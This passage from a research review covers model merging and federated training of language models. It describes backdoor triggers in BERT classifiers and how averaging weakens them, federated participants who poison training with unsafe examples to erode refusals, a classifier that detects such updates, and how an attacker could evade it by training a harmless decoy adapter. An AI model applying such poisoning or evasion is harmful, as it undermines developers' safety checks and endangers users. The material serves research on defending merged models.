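A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether averaging models' weights removes backdoors. They trained five BERT models to classify film reviews, each with a different backdoor that made it call positive reviews negative. They averaged each one with a clean model, then averaged all six together. The table shows how often each trigger worked.

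| Trigger | Backdoored model | Average with one clean model | Average of all six | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of negative reviews | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

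The clean model's rates are above zero because it also misjudges some of the altered reviews. Averaging five compromised models with the clean one worked better than averaging any one compromised model with it, because each backdoored model made up only a sixth of the average. Averaging only the five compromised models worked almost as well, with rates between 4.0% and 48.6%. Across four datasets, averaging all six models cut the triggers' mean success rate from about 95% to about 26%.

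The defence was weaker when the backdoored model had trained for longer. When a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data was averaged with a clean one trained for three, the merged model still responded to the trigger 67.3% of the time. Longer training usually moves the weights further, so an equal average can still give one model more influence. In a fleet, the copies that learned most since the last merge would tend to have the largest effect on the next one.

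Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the limits of averaging in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, reporting that it typically needs three to six models to suppress a backdoor well. When they averaged a larger backdoored classifier with a single clean model, the rare-word trigger still worked 39.3% of the time. Averaging was also less effective when several of the merged models had the same backdoor.

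Li and colleagues instead built a model by taking whole modules from different parents, which is closer to Mendelian inheritance than to blending. This breaks up a backdoor that needs several modules from one parent to work together, and it reduced the 39.3% to 12.2%. But it might also break up a general value, or any other useful disposition, that depends on several modules.

These experiments merged each set of models once. In federated training, a harmful participant could teach its copy the planted behaviour again before every merge, which would keep putting the behaviour back into the merged model.

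### Testing the merged model

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models which each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe merge. Merges of ordinary models in the study stayed about as safe as their parents, so this failure is worth checking for but is not the usual outcome. An unsafe parent does not always make the merge unsafe either, as the Llama pair showed.

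A developer therefore has to test the merged model after every merge. This takes less work than testing the whole fleet, since 100 copies produce one merged model. Testing the copies still helps trace a fault, and Cohere's method of leaving one expert out of each trial merge can also help.

The choice of tests also matters. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) points out that most studies of safety-aware merging used fixed prompts and a narrow range of models or skills. Fixed prompts cannot show how a model responds to someone who rewrites a request after each refusal. Song and Zheng recommend testing merged models adversarially and checking that safety holds at different levels of capability. Zhou and Rodolà's results are a reason to add questions from every domain in which a copy has worked.

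### Refusals and wider values

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether a model gives harmful answers, mostly by sending it requests it should refuse. But a model can keep refusing while it loses the judgement that refusals should be based on. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and another to grade how harmful medical requests were on a four-point scale. They then merged the two copies with equal coefficients, using four standard methods.

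| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harm graded correctly | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Refusal copy | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Grading copy | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Four merges | 81.1–85.3% | 0.6–12.9% | 72.9–81.0% |

All four merges would do well on a test of refusals, but they had almost entirely lost the ability to grade harm, and they refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests. The refusal and grading updates hardly conflicted in direction, but the refusal update was four to five times larger in every layer. Size was probably only part of the cause, because when Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal copy's training data to match the grading copy's, the merges from three of the four methods still graded no more than 10.5% of requests correctly.

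The grading result may overstate how much understanding the merged models lost. Random guessing would get 25% right, so they probably often failed to give a grade at all, as the original model must have done. They may have become less likely to answer in the required form, as well as less able to recognize harm.

Research on merging has begun to cover other values. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) evaluates merged models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and includes a test for needless refusals. But its honesty test checks for made-up answers, which a model can avoid because it has low confidence or has learned the facts, without being any more willing to admit a mistake. To measure that willingness directly, researchers could adapt Hammoud and colleagues' design by merging a model that reports its own errors with one that hides them, giving the merged model long tasks in which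 something goes wrong, and counting how often it admits it.

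## What does federated learning show about copies that train apart?

The experiments with unsafe parents merged each set of models once, but a fleet would merge repeatedly, with every copy going back to its own work in between. The closest existing practice is federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without handing over their data. Researchers have worked on it for a decade and understand its mathematics well, but have only recently begun to test how it affects a language model's safety.

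### Federated averaging step by step

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. They designed it for phones, which hold photos and messages that their owners may not want to upload. Each round has four steps:

1. A central server picks some of the phones at random and sends them the current model.
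2. Each phone trains its copy for a number of steps on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting a phone with twice as many examples twice as heavily, and starts the next round from the result.

If every phone took a single step using all its data, averaging the phones' models would give the same model as one step on the pooled data. But phones have slow connections and may join only a few rounds a day, so McMahan and colleagues let each phone take many steps before sending back its model. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

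Like other merges, federated averaging needs a shared starting point. McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two small networks that had each learned to read digits from 600 images. The averaged network had a lower error on the full training set than either original network if both had started from the same random weights, and a far higher error if they had started from different ones.

### Client drift

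With more than one step per round, the result is no longer the same as training on pooled data. Copies with different data head for different places, and the average of where they end up is not where the pooled data would have led. This is client drift. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, worked it out exactly for quadratic losses, where the error grows with the square of the distance from a participant's best setting. For a model with a single weight *x*, participant *i* has the loss

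$$f_i(x) = \frac{a_i}{2}(x - c_i)^2$$

Here *cᵢ* is the setting that fits the participant's data best, and the curvature *aᵢ* measures how quickly the fit worsens away from it. The gradient is *aᵢ*(*x* − *cᵢ*), so a step of size η multiplies the distance to *cᵢ* by 1 − η*aᵢ*. After *K* steps, the copy has covered this fraction of the distance:

$$w_i = 1 - (1 - \eta a_i)^K$$

If *N* participants count equally, averaging their copies moves the shared model from *x* to

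$$x' = x + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i (c_i - x)$$

It stops moving when the sum is zero, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The setting that minimizes the participants' total loss has the same form, with *aᵢ* in place of *wᵢ*. When *K* is 1, *wᵢ* is η*aᵢ*, so the two settings are the same. If every η*aᵢ* is below 1, every *wᵢ* approaches 1 as *K* grows, and the model's final setting approaches the plain mean of the *cᵢ*.

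Suppose participant A has a curvature of 1 and an optimum of 0, while participant B has a curvature of 9 and an optimum of 10. Their joint optimum is (1 × 0 + 9 × 10)/10, or 9. With a step size of 0.01, federated averaging gives:

| Local steps per round | B's weight relative to A's | Where the model settles | Rounds to close 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 90 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11 |
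| 30 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 3 |
| Very many | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1 |

To see why, suppose both copies start at the joint optimum. A's gradient there is 1 × 9 and B's is 9 × 1 in the other direction, so their first steps cancel. But B is only 1 away from its own optimum and soon reaches it, while A keeps moving toward its own. After 100 steps A is at 3.3, B is almost exactly at 10, and their average is 6.6.

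People accept client drift because training converges faster, as the last column shows. Charles and Konečný describe the drift as faster convergence to a less accurate point, and they found the same trade-off in neural networks, whose losses are not quadratic.

Let *x* stand for how carefully a model handles patients' records, and let B be a hospital whose data strongly support care. The hospital's data count nine times as much as A's with one step per round, but the same as A's with very many steps. The hospital loses more influence in a larger group. If nine participants resemble A and one resembles B, *x* settles at 5 with one step per round, 2.9 with 30 steps and 1 with very many. The longer the copies train apart, the closer the process comes to weighting every copy equally, however strong each copy's evidence is.

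The formula for *x*\* also doesn't contain the model's starting point. If any participant's data bear on a value, the original training affects how long the fleet takes to reach its final level but not what that level is. If no participant's data bear on the value, every *aᵢ* is zero and the value stays where it was. In real networks the value can still move, because training on one behaviour can change another.

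Client drift has a limit. As long as the participants' data stay the same, the fleet stops somewhere between their optima, whereas a shared bias in the earlier model of bias and noise added up without end.

### Ways to reduce the drift

Taking smaller local steps reduces this error. In the two-participant example, 30 steps at a tenth of the size bring the model to 8.9 instead of 7.8, though it needs about 32 rounds instead of 5 to close 99% of the gap. In *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, Charles and Konečný (2020) proved that the local step size controls the error for quadratic losses, and found that tuning it well is often enough to get close to the best achievable result.

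FedProx penalizes each participant for moving away from the shared model by adding (α/2)(*x* − *x*ₛ)² to its loss, where *x*ₛ is the model it received at the start of the round. A copy that trains for a very long time then covers only *aᵢ*/(*aᵢ* + α) of the distance to its optimum, because the penalty offsets the gradient from its data. With α at 9, A covers a tenth of its distance and B covers half, and the merged model settles at 8.3 instead of 5. A larger α brings the merged model closer to 9 but moves the model less in each round.

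SCAFFOLD, a method by Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each step. Before training, the participants work out their gradients at the shared model. During training, each one subtracts its own gradient at that point and adds the average of everyone's. For a copy at position *y*, the corrected gradient in the example is

$$a_i(y - x_s) + g(x_s)$$

where *g*(*x*ₛ) is the average gradient at the shared model. At 9 that average is zero, and each copy begins with *y* equal to *x*ₛ, so neither copy moves no matter how many steps it takes. The model can therefore settle at the joint optimum even with long separations. The price is extra traffic, since the participants exchange a correction as large as the model itself, and a participant that misses several rounds works with an outdated one.

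These methods would help the hospital, because they restore the influence of strong evidence, but they would not keep a fleet at its original values. If the participants' combined data favour less honesty, the fleet will become less honest even if the correction is perfect. FedProx does not prevent this, because its penalty measures the distance from the latest merge, which moves every round. To keep the fleet near its original values, the penalty would have to measure the distance from a fixed reference copy.

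### The averaging interval and migration

In population genetics, selection similarly makes populations in different places diverge, while migration makes them more alike. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring in one valley, and 1% of the valley's animals in each generation are newcomers without it. In the simplest model, where each animal inherits the gene from one parent, the gene settles at a frequency of about 79%. If 5% are newcomers, it disappears. Letting copies train longer between merges is like reducing migration.

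Unlike migration, federated averaging replaces every copy at each merge, so the copies begin the next round identical and have to relearn any local difference, however useful it was. Migration replaces only a few animals, so a local trait can last if it is useful enough. Averaging also dilutes what each copy learned, whereas migrants pass on whole genes. A developer could get closer to migration by moving each copy only part of the way towards the average.

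### Language models trained in several places

Developers now train large language models in much the same way, so the chips don't all have to be in one building. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the text, and the sites average their changes after a set number of steps. DiLoCo applies this average with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that momentum greatly improves on plain averaging. In a learning fleet, momentum would also amplify any bias that pushed the same way in every round.

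The Google team divided each model into 24 fragments and merged one per training step, so each fragment merged every 24 steps. They trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using eight separate groups of chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The scores held up when the team simulated constant hardware failures. Douillard (2026) adds in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed.

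Outsiders can also take part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. According to Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, there were about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. They merged every 30 steps, or more than 3,600 times over the run. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, but it did worse on some tests of common sense. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* has since announced distributed training at the scale of 100 billion weights. It also criticizes Covenant's hardware requirement, which costs each participant about $50 an hour and so excludes almost everyone.

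Long intervals do some damage here too. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that with more local steps the copies diverge further, and their average becomes a poorer guide to the update that close coordination would have produced. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) gives figures for a small language model, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error:

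| Copies | Merged every step | Every 128 steps | Every 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 36.0 |

The losses are modest, and with four copies the middle interval gave the best result. Together with Covenant's thousands of merges, this is good evidence that repeated averaging need not degrade a model's skills. But the copies in such runs usually learn from different shares of the same mixture of text. In the two-participant example, this would be like giving A and B the same optimum, where the model would settle at any interval. Copies working for hospitals, law firms and game studios would have much less in common.

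In Covenant, a validator measures how much each participant's update improves prediction of sample text, and the best-scoring updates enter the merge. The validator penalizes participants whose updates help more on random text than on their assigned text, since this suggests they copied someone else's work. These checks make sense for training on web text, but an update that made the model more honest would earn credit only if it also improved prediction.

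### Participants who train on harmful answers

A malicious participant in federated training can keep restoring bad behaviour between merges. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) was the first study of this threat to language models' safety. It found that attackers only had to replace their training data with unsafe examples, which they could generate automatically.

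Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with different numbers of attackers in *Safe-FedLLM*. They simulated ten participants with 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the server chose three participants at random, each trained an adapter for ten steps, and the server averaged the results. In the runs below, ordinary participants trained on real conversations with chatbots, while attackers trained on examples from BeaverTails, a collection of unsafe questions and answers. A judge model decided whether each answer to a harmful request was safe. Usefulness was scored out of 10.

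| Harmful participants | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers | Llama: usefulness | Qwen2.5 7B: safe answers | Qwen: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8% | 2.7 | 96.2% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 3.2 | 66.9% | 5.1 |
| 30% | 14.8% | 3.2 | 44.2% | 5.2 |
| 40% | 7.3% | 3.3 | 39.8% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 3.3 | 24.4% | 5.2 |

Two harmful participants out of ten eliminated nearly three-quarters of Llama's safe answers and about three-tenths of Qwen's. Usefulness barely changed or rose slightly, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have missed the problem.

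The sampling helps explain how two participants could have such a large effect. When the server draws three of the ten participants, at least one of the two is drawn in 53% of rounds, and their share of the average in those rounds is at least a third. The large loss also fits the earlier finding that behaviour need not follow the average of the weights. However, the experiment had only ten participants and measured only answers to harmful requests. In a fleet of 10,000 copies, an attacker would need to control 2,000 to reach the same share.

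### Telling harmful updates from ordinary ones

The 2024 study concluded that a server can hardly distinguish harmful participants from ordinary ones by examining their models, but Tao and colleagues found that it can if it first learns from labelled examples. They trained a linear classifier on changes to the first layer's adapter, using updates known to be harmful or harmless. During federated training, the server gave suspicious updates less weight and skipped the merge when nearly all the updates looked suspicious.

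As the shared model changed over the rounds, its updates looked less like the examples the classifier had learned from, and the classifier became less precise. The best version avoided this by having each participant train a second, "shadow" adapter, which the server used for detection but never merged. For Llama, this version caught at least 99.3% of harmful updates and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of ordinary ones. When 30% of participants were harmful, it raised the share of safe answers from 14.8% to 77.1%, about the same as with no harmful participants.

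These results are excellent, but the conditions were favourable. The classifier had learned from different examples in the same harmful collections that the attackers used. Participants also had to start their adapters from the same random numbers used for the classifier's training data. A classifier trained for one model may fail on another. Because each participant trains its own shadow adapter, an attacker who knew about the check could train that adapter on harmless text and the real one on something else.

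The 2024 study proposed a remedy that doesn't require finding the attackers. After federated training, the server has a language model write examples of safe answers and fine-tunes the shared model on them. This would also treat accidental safety losses.

### Safety loss with only well-meaning participants

Most fleets would have few attackers, so it matters more what happens when everyone means well. Direct evidence is scarce. The best available comes from the runs in which Tao and colleagues included no harmful participants:

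| Source of the conversations | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers | Qwen2.5 7B: safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| WildChat | 53.8% | 95.0% |

Both sources are collections of real conversations with chatbots, yet Llama's safety score differed by 22 points depending on which one the participants used. Repeat runs differed by only about one point, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Qwen's score hardly differed. Tao and colleagues give no scores for the models before training, so their results can't show whether either collection made Llama less safe.

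Experiments on single models give more reason for concern. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples, one safety-trained model complied with 83.0% of harmful requests. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training reduced this only to 54.2%. Filters offer little help because they screen for toxic text and these examples contain none, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

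If ordinary work weakens refusals in every copy, averaging the copies' weights preserves that shared bias. A detector like the one in *Safe-FedLLM* would probably miss the change, since it learned to treat updates from ordinary conversations as harmless. Researchers could find out whether ordinary work has this effect with a simple experiment. They would measure a safety-trained model's refusals and honesty before federated training, then repeat the tests during several hundred rounds with only harmless participants who do different kinds of work.

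### Rules that discard outliers

Another defence is to judge each update only by how far it lies from the others. Engineers call a participant "Byzantine" if it might send anything, whether through malice or a fault, and they have devised many rules to limit the damage. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours.

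These rules did little for Llama in the 30% test. Krum's multi-update version raised safe answers from 14.8% to 20.6%, and the trimmed mean lowered them to 11.3%. The rules did somewhat better with Qwen, where multi-update Krum raised safe answers from 44.2% to 59.0%. But the test put them at a disadvantage because the server merged only three updates per round, and *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) gives Krum's minimum as five when one is harmful. In 18% of rounds, at least two of the three updates would have come from harmful participants, leaving any ordinary one as the outlier.

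With larger groups the rules should resist attackers better, but they would also discard legitimate minority values. Suppose that 100 copies either make a certain change to a weight, which counts as 1, or leave it alone, which counts as 0:

| Copies that made the change | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 |

For a value that most copies hold, the median is better than the average, because it keeps the value at full strength even if 40 copies have lost it. But the median removes a minority value completely, so the value never builds up, while averaging leaves a trace that can grow if the minority relearns the value in each generation.

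Distance alone doesn't show why an update is unusual. A hospital's copy that has learned to take extra care with records may be as far from the rest as an attacker's copy. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) explains that distance-based rules generally assume participants have similar data. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that in practice participants collect data in different environments and with different preferences.

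The rules can fail even when nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) gives the example of an odd number of participants who alternately hold +1 and −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, so one extra participant decides the outcome. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* reports a real case in a set of skin images from six medical centres, one of which had 53.4% of the images. When the server used a median weighted by the amount of data, that centre determined the whole result. If it had been an attacker, the server would have adopted its update entirely.

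Bucketing reduces the problem by averaging participants in small random groups before applying the rule. With pairs, about half the groups in the +1 and −1 example average to 0, and the median is also 0. But bucketing doesn't preserve a rare value. If one of ten copies has made a change, one of the five pairs has half of it, and the median of the pairs is still 0. Bucketing can also reduce the number of attackers that a rule withstands, since one attacker corrupts the average of a whole group.

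A developer could instead use distance only to choose which copies to examine. The server would set an unusual copy aside and run the fleet's value tests on it. If the copy had begun to help with harmful requests, the developer would leave it out of the merge. If it had become more careful with patients' records, the developer could preserve that change outside the merge.

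## When do models that keep learning and merging become incompatible?

In federated averaging, every copy restarts from the same merged weights after each round, so the copies can diverge only within a single round of training. If each copy instead kept its own weights and merged with one partner at a time, the copies could diverge until merging did damage. Separated animal populations can similarly lose the ability to produce healthy offspring together, which biologists call reproductive isolation. Gilestro looked for an equivalent in AI models, both in a population that learned and merged for six generations and in pairs of models that differed in chosen ways.

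### Six generations of learning and merging

Gilestro started three lineages from one base model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and taught each lineage six skills, one per generation. The skills, which came from public datasets, were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering school science questions, choosing the most sensible ending to a description, finding an answer in a passage, answering yes/no questions, and working out what a pronoun refers to. A program marked every answer right or wrong.

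Each lineage kept its skills in an adapter. A child inherited its parent's adapter and trained it on 300 examples of the new skill, plus 150 replayed examples of skills its lineage had learned earlier. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so early on they had no skills in common, but by the sixth generation all three had learned the same six.

After training, a lineage could merge with a partner. Gilestro mixed the two adapters in proportions of 50:50, 70:30 and 30:70, and kept the mix that scored best on 20 validation questions per skill. A lineage that had to merge therefore took on at least 30% of its partner's adapter. The table shows the final accuracy across all six skills, averaged over three runs.

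| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge up to generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge every generation with the lineage's own ancestor | 0.66 |
| Merge every generation with a contemporary | 0.27 |
| The same, but replay examples the models generated | 0.31 |

Lineages that had to merge with a contemporary model kept up with the unmerged ones for three generations, then their scores fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.31 on these datasets. The scoring programs accept only answers in that format, so the final models had probably lost the ability to produce it as well as the skills being tested.

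Merging helped at first. Lineages that could decline a merge began at 0.68, compared with 0.60 for those that never merged, but the lead soon disappeared. A single model that learned all six skills alone also reached 0.80, so merging brought no lasting gain. However, merging could add little in this experiment because every lineage eventually learned every skill. In a fleet whose copies do different jobs, a copy might encounter most of the others' skills only through a merge.

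### Merges that a lineage can decline

The rule that allowed refusals kept the unchanged parent unless a merged candidate scored higher. It rejected 44% of merges in the first generation and all of them in the sixth. But stopping all merging after generation 2 worked equally well, at 0.793 compared with 0.792 for the refusal rule. The refusals helped by ending the merging in time, and there is no sign that they selected better partners.

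A developer who allows refusals doesn't need to know in advance when to stop. But the rule protects only what the validation questions measure, and Gilestro measured skills. If a developer added 20 questions about honesty, a fall from 95% to 90% on them would be just one more wrong answer, which a small gain in skill could easily outweigh. Protecting a value this way would take many more questions and a separate limit on how far the score for that value may fall.

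### Merging with an ancestor

The ancestor in Gilestro's experiment was the lineage's own adapter from three generations earlier. It lacked the three newest skills but had learned everything else in the same way as its descendant. Merging with the ancestor worked better than merging with a contemporary in every run, but it still worked much worse than not merging, probably because each merge diluted the newest skills.

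Merging with an ancestor would also pull a lineage's values back towards an earlier state, but the ancestor itself moves forward with every generation. Suppose that learning shifts a value by *b* per generation, that the merge gives the ancestor a weight of *w*, and that behaviour follows the average. Let *v* be the steady movement per generation. Before the merge, the child is 2*v* + *b* ahead of its ancestor, and afterwards it has to be 3*v* ahead, so

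$$3v = (1-w)(2v+b), \qquad v = \frac{1-w}{1+2w}\,b$$

With equal weights, the value moves at a quarter of its original speed, so after 100 generations it has still moved by 25*b*. New skills also build up more slowly. Only a reference copy that never changes would stop the value from moving.

### What caused the collapse

Gilestro suspected that two of the datasets conflicted. Both require a choice between two options, but the answers are "yes" or "no" in one and "1" or "2" in the other. To test this, he ran the population twice more, first with these datasets in the first two generations and then with them in the last two. Under compulsory merging, accuracy collapsed both times, ending at 0.28 and 0.39, while lineages that never merged reached 0.80 and 0.78. When the conflicting datasets came early, accuracy under compulsory merging dipped, recovered by generation 3 and collapsed from generation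 5. When they came late, the collapse began in generation 4, before any lineage had trained on the conflicting pair.

Another schedule tested whether lineages decline merges because their partners have nothing new to offer. All three lineages began with the same skill, so partners had nothing new to offer at first. They had a lot to offer by generation 3 and nothing again at the end, yet refusals rose with each generation. Across both schedules, after controlling for generation, Gilestro detected no relation between refusals and what the partner could contribute.

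These experiments cannot separate the effect of longer training from the effect of holding more skills, because both increase with each generation. Gilestro concludes that conflicts determine how much damage each merge does, while something that grows with the generations determines when lineages stop recovering. The late-conflict runs fit the claim about generations better than the claim about conflicts, since they collapsed without the known conflict. A fairer test would give some lineages six generations of training on one skill and others the same amount of training spread over six skills.

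Repeated averaging doesn't always cause this collapse. The Covenant run merged more than 3,600 times and still produced a capable model. Its participants restarted from shared weights after every merge and learned from similar text, whereas Gilestro's lineages each continued from their own adapter and learned different skills. He tested only one base model, three lineages and one adapter size, and a larger adapter might have lasted longer.

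### Growing apart and disagreeing

The tests on pairs isolate conflict much better. In one, Gilestro made two copies of a small image classifier and trained them on separate classes for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each copy forgot the other's classes and classified only about 50% of all the images correctly. Averaging the two copies produced a model that classified 95.5% correctly, however long they had trained apart.

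When copies learned different labels for the same images, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of relabelled classes rose. To check whether this was only because the networks' hidden units were ordered differently, Gilestro reordered and rescaled the units to match before averaging the networks. This cut the extra error from merging from 0.04 to 0.001 for two networks that had learned the same task from different random starts, but only from 0.502 to 0.497 for networks with conflicting labels.

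Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as sorting a list without a stated direction. In three runs, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these requests, while the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25. Specialists in unrelated tasks merged without harm. When they trained for 12 passes through their data instead of one, the merged model's accuracy on their tasks rose from 76% to 95%.

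If two parent models give opposite answers to a share *c* of the questions, any single model's average agreement with them is at most 1 − *c*/2, so some loss is unavoidable. But the merged models scored below both parents, while a model that adopted one parent's convention would have scored as well as that parent. Averaging had damaged the ability itself, perhaps because there is no useful midpoint between sorting in ascending and descending order.

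Longer training alone did no harm in the pairs, so the number of skills is a more likely cause of the collapse than the age of the adapters. This evidence is indirect, because each pair merged only once.

### Predicting the damage before a merge

Gilestro then tested whether a developer could predict a bad merge. He built 39 pairs of specialists, some with conflicting conventions, some that shared training questions without conflict, and some that had trained for longer on different tasks. He measured the damage as the gap between the merged model's accuracy and the accuracy the pair would reach if each task went to the parent trained on it.

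The best predictor of damage was how often the two parents gave different answers to the same questions. Its rank correlation with the damage was 0.45, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. When Gilestro predicted each type of pair from the others, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.40. Neither the distance between the parents' weight updates nor the similarity of the updates' directions had a detectable relation to the damage. With so few pairs, the differences between predictors were not statistically significant. Frequent disagreement is therefore a good reason to examine a merge closely, but merges between parents that rarely disagree still need testing.

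In an early version of this test, the similarity of the updates appeared to be the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared questions without conflict. Conflicting parents had trained on the same questions, which made their updates similar, so the similarity had reflected shared training data.

Other researchers have also found that weights are a poor guide to compatibility. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 28 pairs of language models trained on different tasks. For four of five merging methods, the damage was related to how much the parents' internal activity differed on the same inputs. None of their four measures of conflict between weights was significantly related to the damage. The tasks also mattered far more than the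 merging method. When they merged eight models with 7 billion weights, one task lost between 45% and 79% of its accuracy under every method, while another lost less than 2% under four of the five.

Predicting whether a merge will succeed is less simple for image models. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 190 pairs and found no single measure that predicted success well. Combinations of 28 measures correlated with success at 0.45 to 0.70, and which measures were useful varied with the merging method. The most consistent predictor was whether the parents' gradients agreed, meaning whether further training would push their weights in similar directions. Gilestro points out that neither study controlled for shared training data.

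The choice of test prompts can hide interference. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) measures interference by comparing each merged model's output with the output expected if the effects of its two updates simply added together. On code prompts, merging a code adapter with a safety adapter caused about six percentage points more interference than merging the code adapter with a mathematics adapter. On mathematics prompts, the difference was 0.1 points.

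The format of the prompt mattered just as much. On one set of 60 public code prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. It shrank to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used to train the adapters, and grew to 12.5 in a chat format that was new to the adapters. These figures cover only the first word or word fragment of each answer. Across whole reference answers to code prompts, the gap was 3.7 points. Zhu and colleagues also ran the complete programs that the merged models wrote, but the results were too imprecise to show whether there was a gap. Still, a developer who tested a merge only in the training format could easily miss a problem.

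### The dispute over longer training

Gilestro's finding that longer training did no harm contradicts a careful earlier study. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) merged seven or eight specialists at a time and found that longer training usually made the merged model worse, even as the specialists improved. For adapters on an image model, merges were most accurate after 64 to 128 training steps. By 2,048 steps, accuracy had fallen by 5 to 6 percentage points with plain averaging and by more than 16 with TIES, which trims small changes and resolves conflicts of direction. Plain averaging of fully fine-tuned models was an exception, with almost no loss of accuracy.

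Horoi and colleagues argue that models become harder to merge when they memorize unusual examples. After the first 100 training steps, the hardest 10% of examples accounted for over half of the remaining training error. Learning them changes weights in ways that help with little else, and those changes interfere when the models merge. Of the examples that a specialist model got right but the merged model got wrong, more than half were among the hardest 30%. They recommend stopping training early.

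Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found in *Are We Merging the Right Models?* that when models become incompatible depends on the merging method. They trained five specialist models, for mathematics, code, instructions, languages and safety, for between a quarter and five times as long as each one's best stopping point, then merged them. At five times, plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy on the four skills other than safety, but the TIES merging method did best with specialists trained past their best stopping point. They also measured refusals, the closest measure of a trained value in this dispute. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the merged model with 4 billion weights refused.

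| Training time (1 = best stopping point) | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 25.5% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 64.0% |

Longer training did not always help TIES. With 2 billion weights, its refusal rate fell from 36.0% when training ended at the best stopping point to 16.5% when training lasted three times as long. Models merged by plain averaging refused little at any size, which is consistent with dilution, since only one of the five specialists had learned to refuse.

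The three sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Horoi and colleagues | Kozodoi and colleagues | Gilestro's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models merged at once | 7 or 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Language models | T5 | Qwen 3.5 | Qwen2.5 |
| Adapter width | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Effect of longer training | Mostly harmful | Harmful for averaging, often helpful for TIES | Helpful |

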